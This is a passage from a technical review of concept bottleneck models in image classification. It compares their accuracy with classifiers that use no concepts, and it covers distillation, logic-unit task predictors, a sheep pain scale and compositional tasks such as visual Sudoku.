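Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier on the image features. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it scored over 85% with random strings of letters as its "concepts", and did equally well with vocabulary from Roman law.

Adding a nonlinear step to the concept predictor makes accuracy depend on the phrases. Replacing them with random strings then lowers accuracy by about 25 points, to about 60%. Guessing would score 1%, so the concept values must still contain a great deal of information unrelated to their names.

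The study then tried to reduce the remaining gap by distillation, training the bottleneck to imitate a linear classifier that had been trained directly on the image features. The classifier might give a photograph a 60% chance of showing a husky and a 30% chance of showing a wolf, which gives the bottleneck more information to learn from than the label "husky" alone.

| Model | ImageNet100 | Places365 |
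|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 82.27 | 33.64 |
| Bottleneck with distillation | 85.47 | 35.44 |
| Classifier without concepts | 91.30 | 47.33 |

Distillation closes about a third of the gap on ImageNet100 but only an eighth on Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. Distillation trains only the last layer, so it can't add information to the concept scores. The bottleneck must have been making poor use of information it already had, so part of the loss came from the task predictor's training. The study warns that distilled models still need checking for leakage, because they may just have become better at using what the scores leak.

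The rest of the gap depends heavily on the vision-language model. On ImageNet100, replacing SAIL with SigLIP while keeping the same image network narrowed the gap from 5.7 points to 1.2. With SigLIP and a stronger image network, the bottleneck scored 96.1% and the classifier without concepts scored 96.6%. The improvement could come from better concept recognition or from concept scores that leak more information, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

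### Replacing the linear layer with logic

If linear task predictors are too simple for photographs, more expressive ones should help. Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, in *LogicCBMs*, insert a layer of logic units between the concepts and the final linear layer. Each unit takes two concepts and learns which of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs to use. One of them is "exactly one of the two", which suits an animal like the arctic fox, whose fur is either white or brown. For concept values $a$ and $b$, the model approximates it as

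$$a + b - 2ab$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, this gives 0.74.

In the first test, the model made no errors on CLEVR-style scenes whose classes follow logical rules, such as "a sphere or a cone, but not both", and it recovered all three rules exactly. Deep Concept Reasoner made errors in 0.4% to 1.7% of cases. Interpretable models again lose almost no accuracy when they have complete concepts and a suitable task predictor.

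The results on photographs are harder to interpret. AwA2 contains pictures of animals, and CIFAR-100 has small pictures in 100 classes.

| Bottleneck | Birds | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, soft concept values | 75.20 | 88.81 | 55.39 |
| Hard concept values | 63.57 | 82.97 | 47.40 |
| Neural network as task predictor | 72.63 | 89.15 | 65.00 |
| Logic units | 81.13 | 90.04 | 68.46 |

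On CIFAR-100, the neural network and the logic units both beat the linear layer by about 10 points or more, so the linear layer was probably too simple. On birds, the neural network did worse than the linear layer, even though the network can represent more. The linear layer's simplicity therefore can't be the main problem there, and something else must explain the six points the logic units gained.

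When Vemuri and colleagues trained the logic model on the annotated bird attributes instead of predicted ones, it scored only 64%, 17 points lower. The predicted attributes probably carry extra information about the species, although noise in the annotations may account for some of the difference. The lower scores with hard values also suggest this. The study shows that logic units improve on other bottlenecks, but it doesn't include an end-to-end network, so it doesn't show how close they come to a black box in accuracy.

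### Pain in sheep

Veterinary researchers have a scale for judging a sheep's pain from facial signs such as rotated ears and partly closed eyes. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, built a bottleneck that predicts eight of these signs and passes them to a linear layer, which chooses between no, moderate and severe pain. They report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Always answering "no pain" is right for 69% of the images but has a kappa of 0.

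The bottleneck had a kappa of 0.524 ± 0.077, compared with 0.609 ± 0.046 for an image encoder that offers no explanation. The gap in accuracy was smaller, 80.4% against 83.1%. There were only 484 images, 24 of them showing severe pain, and the difference is about the size of the variation between test splits, so it may partly be noise.

The most likely problem is perception. The model recognised 97.5% of flat ears and open eyes, the common states, but only 52.5% of rotated ears and 32.4% of flipped ones. The dataset has only 34 flipped ears. The task predictor should be adequate, because the correct answer is the highest pain level in any part of the face, which a linear layer can represent by giving signs of severe pain much larger weights.

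Removing the concept labels from training cut concept accuracy from 80.1% to 10.9% but left kappa unchanged, which doesn't fit this account. If misread signs were the main problem, kappa should have improved once the model no longer had to match its eight values to the labelled signs. Reducing the whole face to eight numbers may itself lower accuracy. Letting the model share information between neighbouring parts of the face raised kappa by 0.078 but lowered concept accuracy by 11 points, because the scores for an ear then also reflected the eyes.

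### Are compositional tasks where interpretable models do worst?

These results point the other way. The table shows the comparisons that include a model without concepts.

| Task | Measure | With concepts | Without concepts | Likely source of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Sudoku | average precision | 99.7 | 52.7 | none |
| Knee x-rays | error (lower is better) | 0.418 | 0.425 | none |
| Birds, joint training | accuracy | 80.1 | 83.8 | missing concepts, partly hidden |
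| ImageNet100, distilled | accuracy | 85.5 | 91.3 | poor concept scores, task predictor |
| Places365, distilled | accuracy | 35.4 | 47.3 | probably missing concepts |
| Sheep pain | kappa | 0.524 | 0.609 | perception or too few values |

Concept-based models lose the most accuracy when classifying photographs, where the concepts mostly act as separate pieces of evidence. The concept-based model has its largest lead on Sudoku, the most compositional task in the table.

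That comparison is biased towards compositional tasks, however. Researchers usually design them around a known rule and a short list of concepts, so the concepts are complete and the model can be given the rule, whereas nobody has a rule for recognising a kitchen. Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence. Removing the concepts for 0 and 1 from digit addition left the rule unchanged but lowered the accuracy of Debot and colleagues' bottleneck by about 25 points. Koh and colleagues used the same training schemes for x-rays and birds, and the bottleneck reduced accuracy only on birds, where the concepts were less complete.

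Combining concepts does add one difficulty, because errors in individual concepts compound. The card model identified 86% of cards correctly but got 40% of four-card totals wrong. A bird classifier, by contrast, can get one attribute in seven wrong and often still identify the right species.
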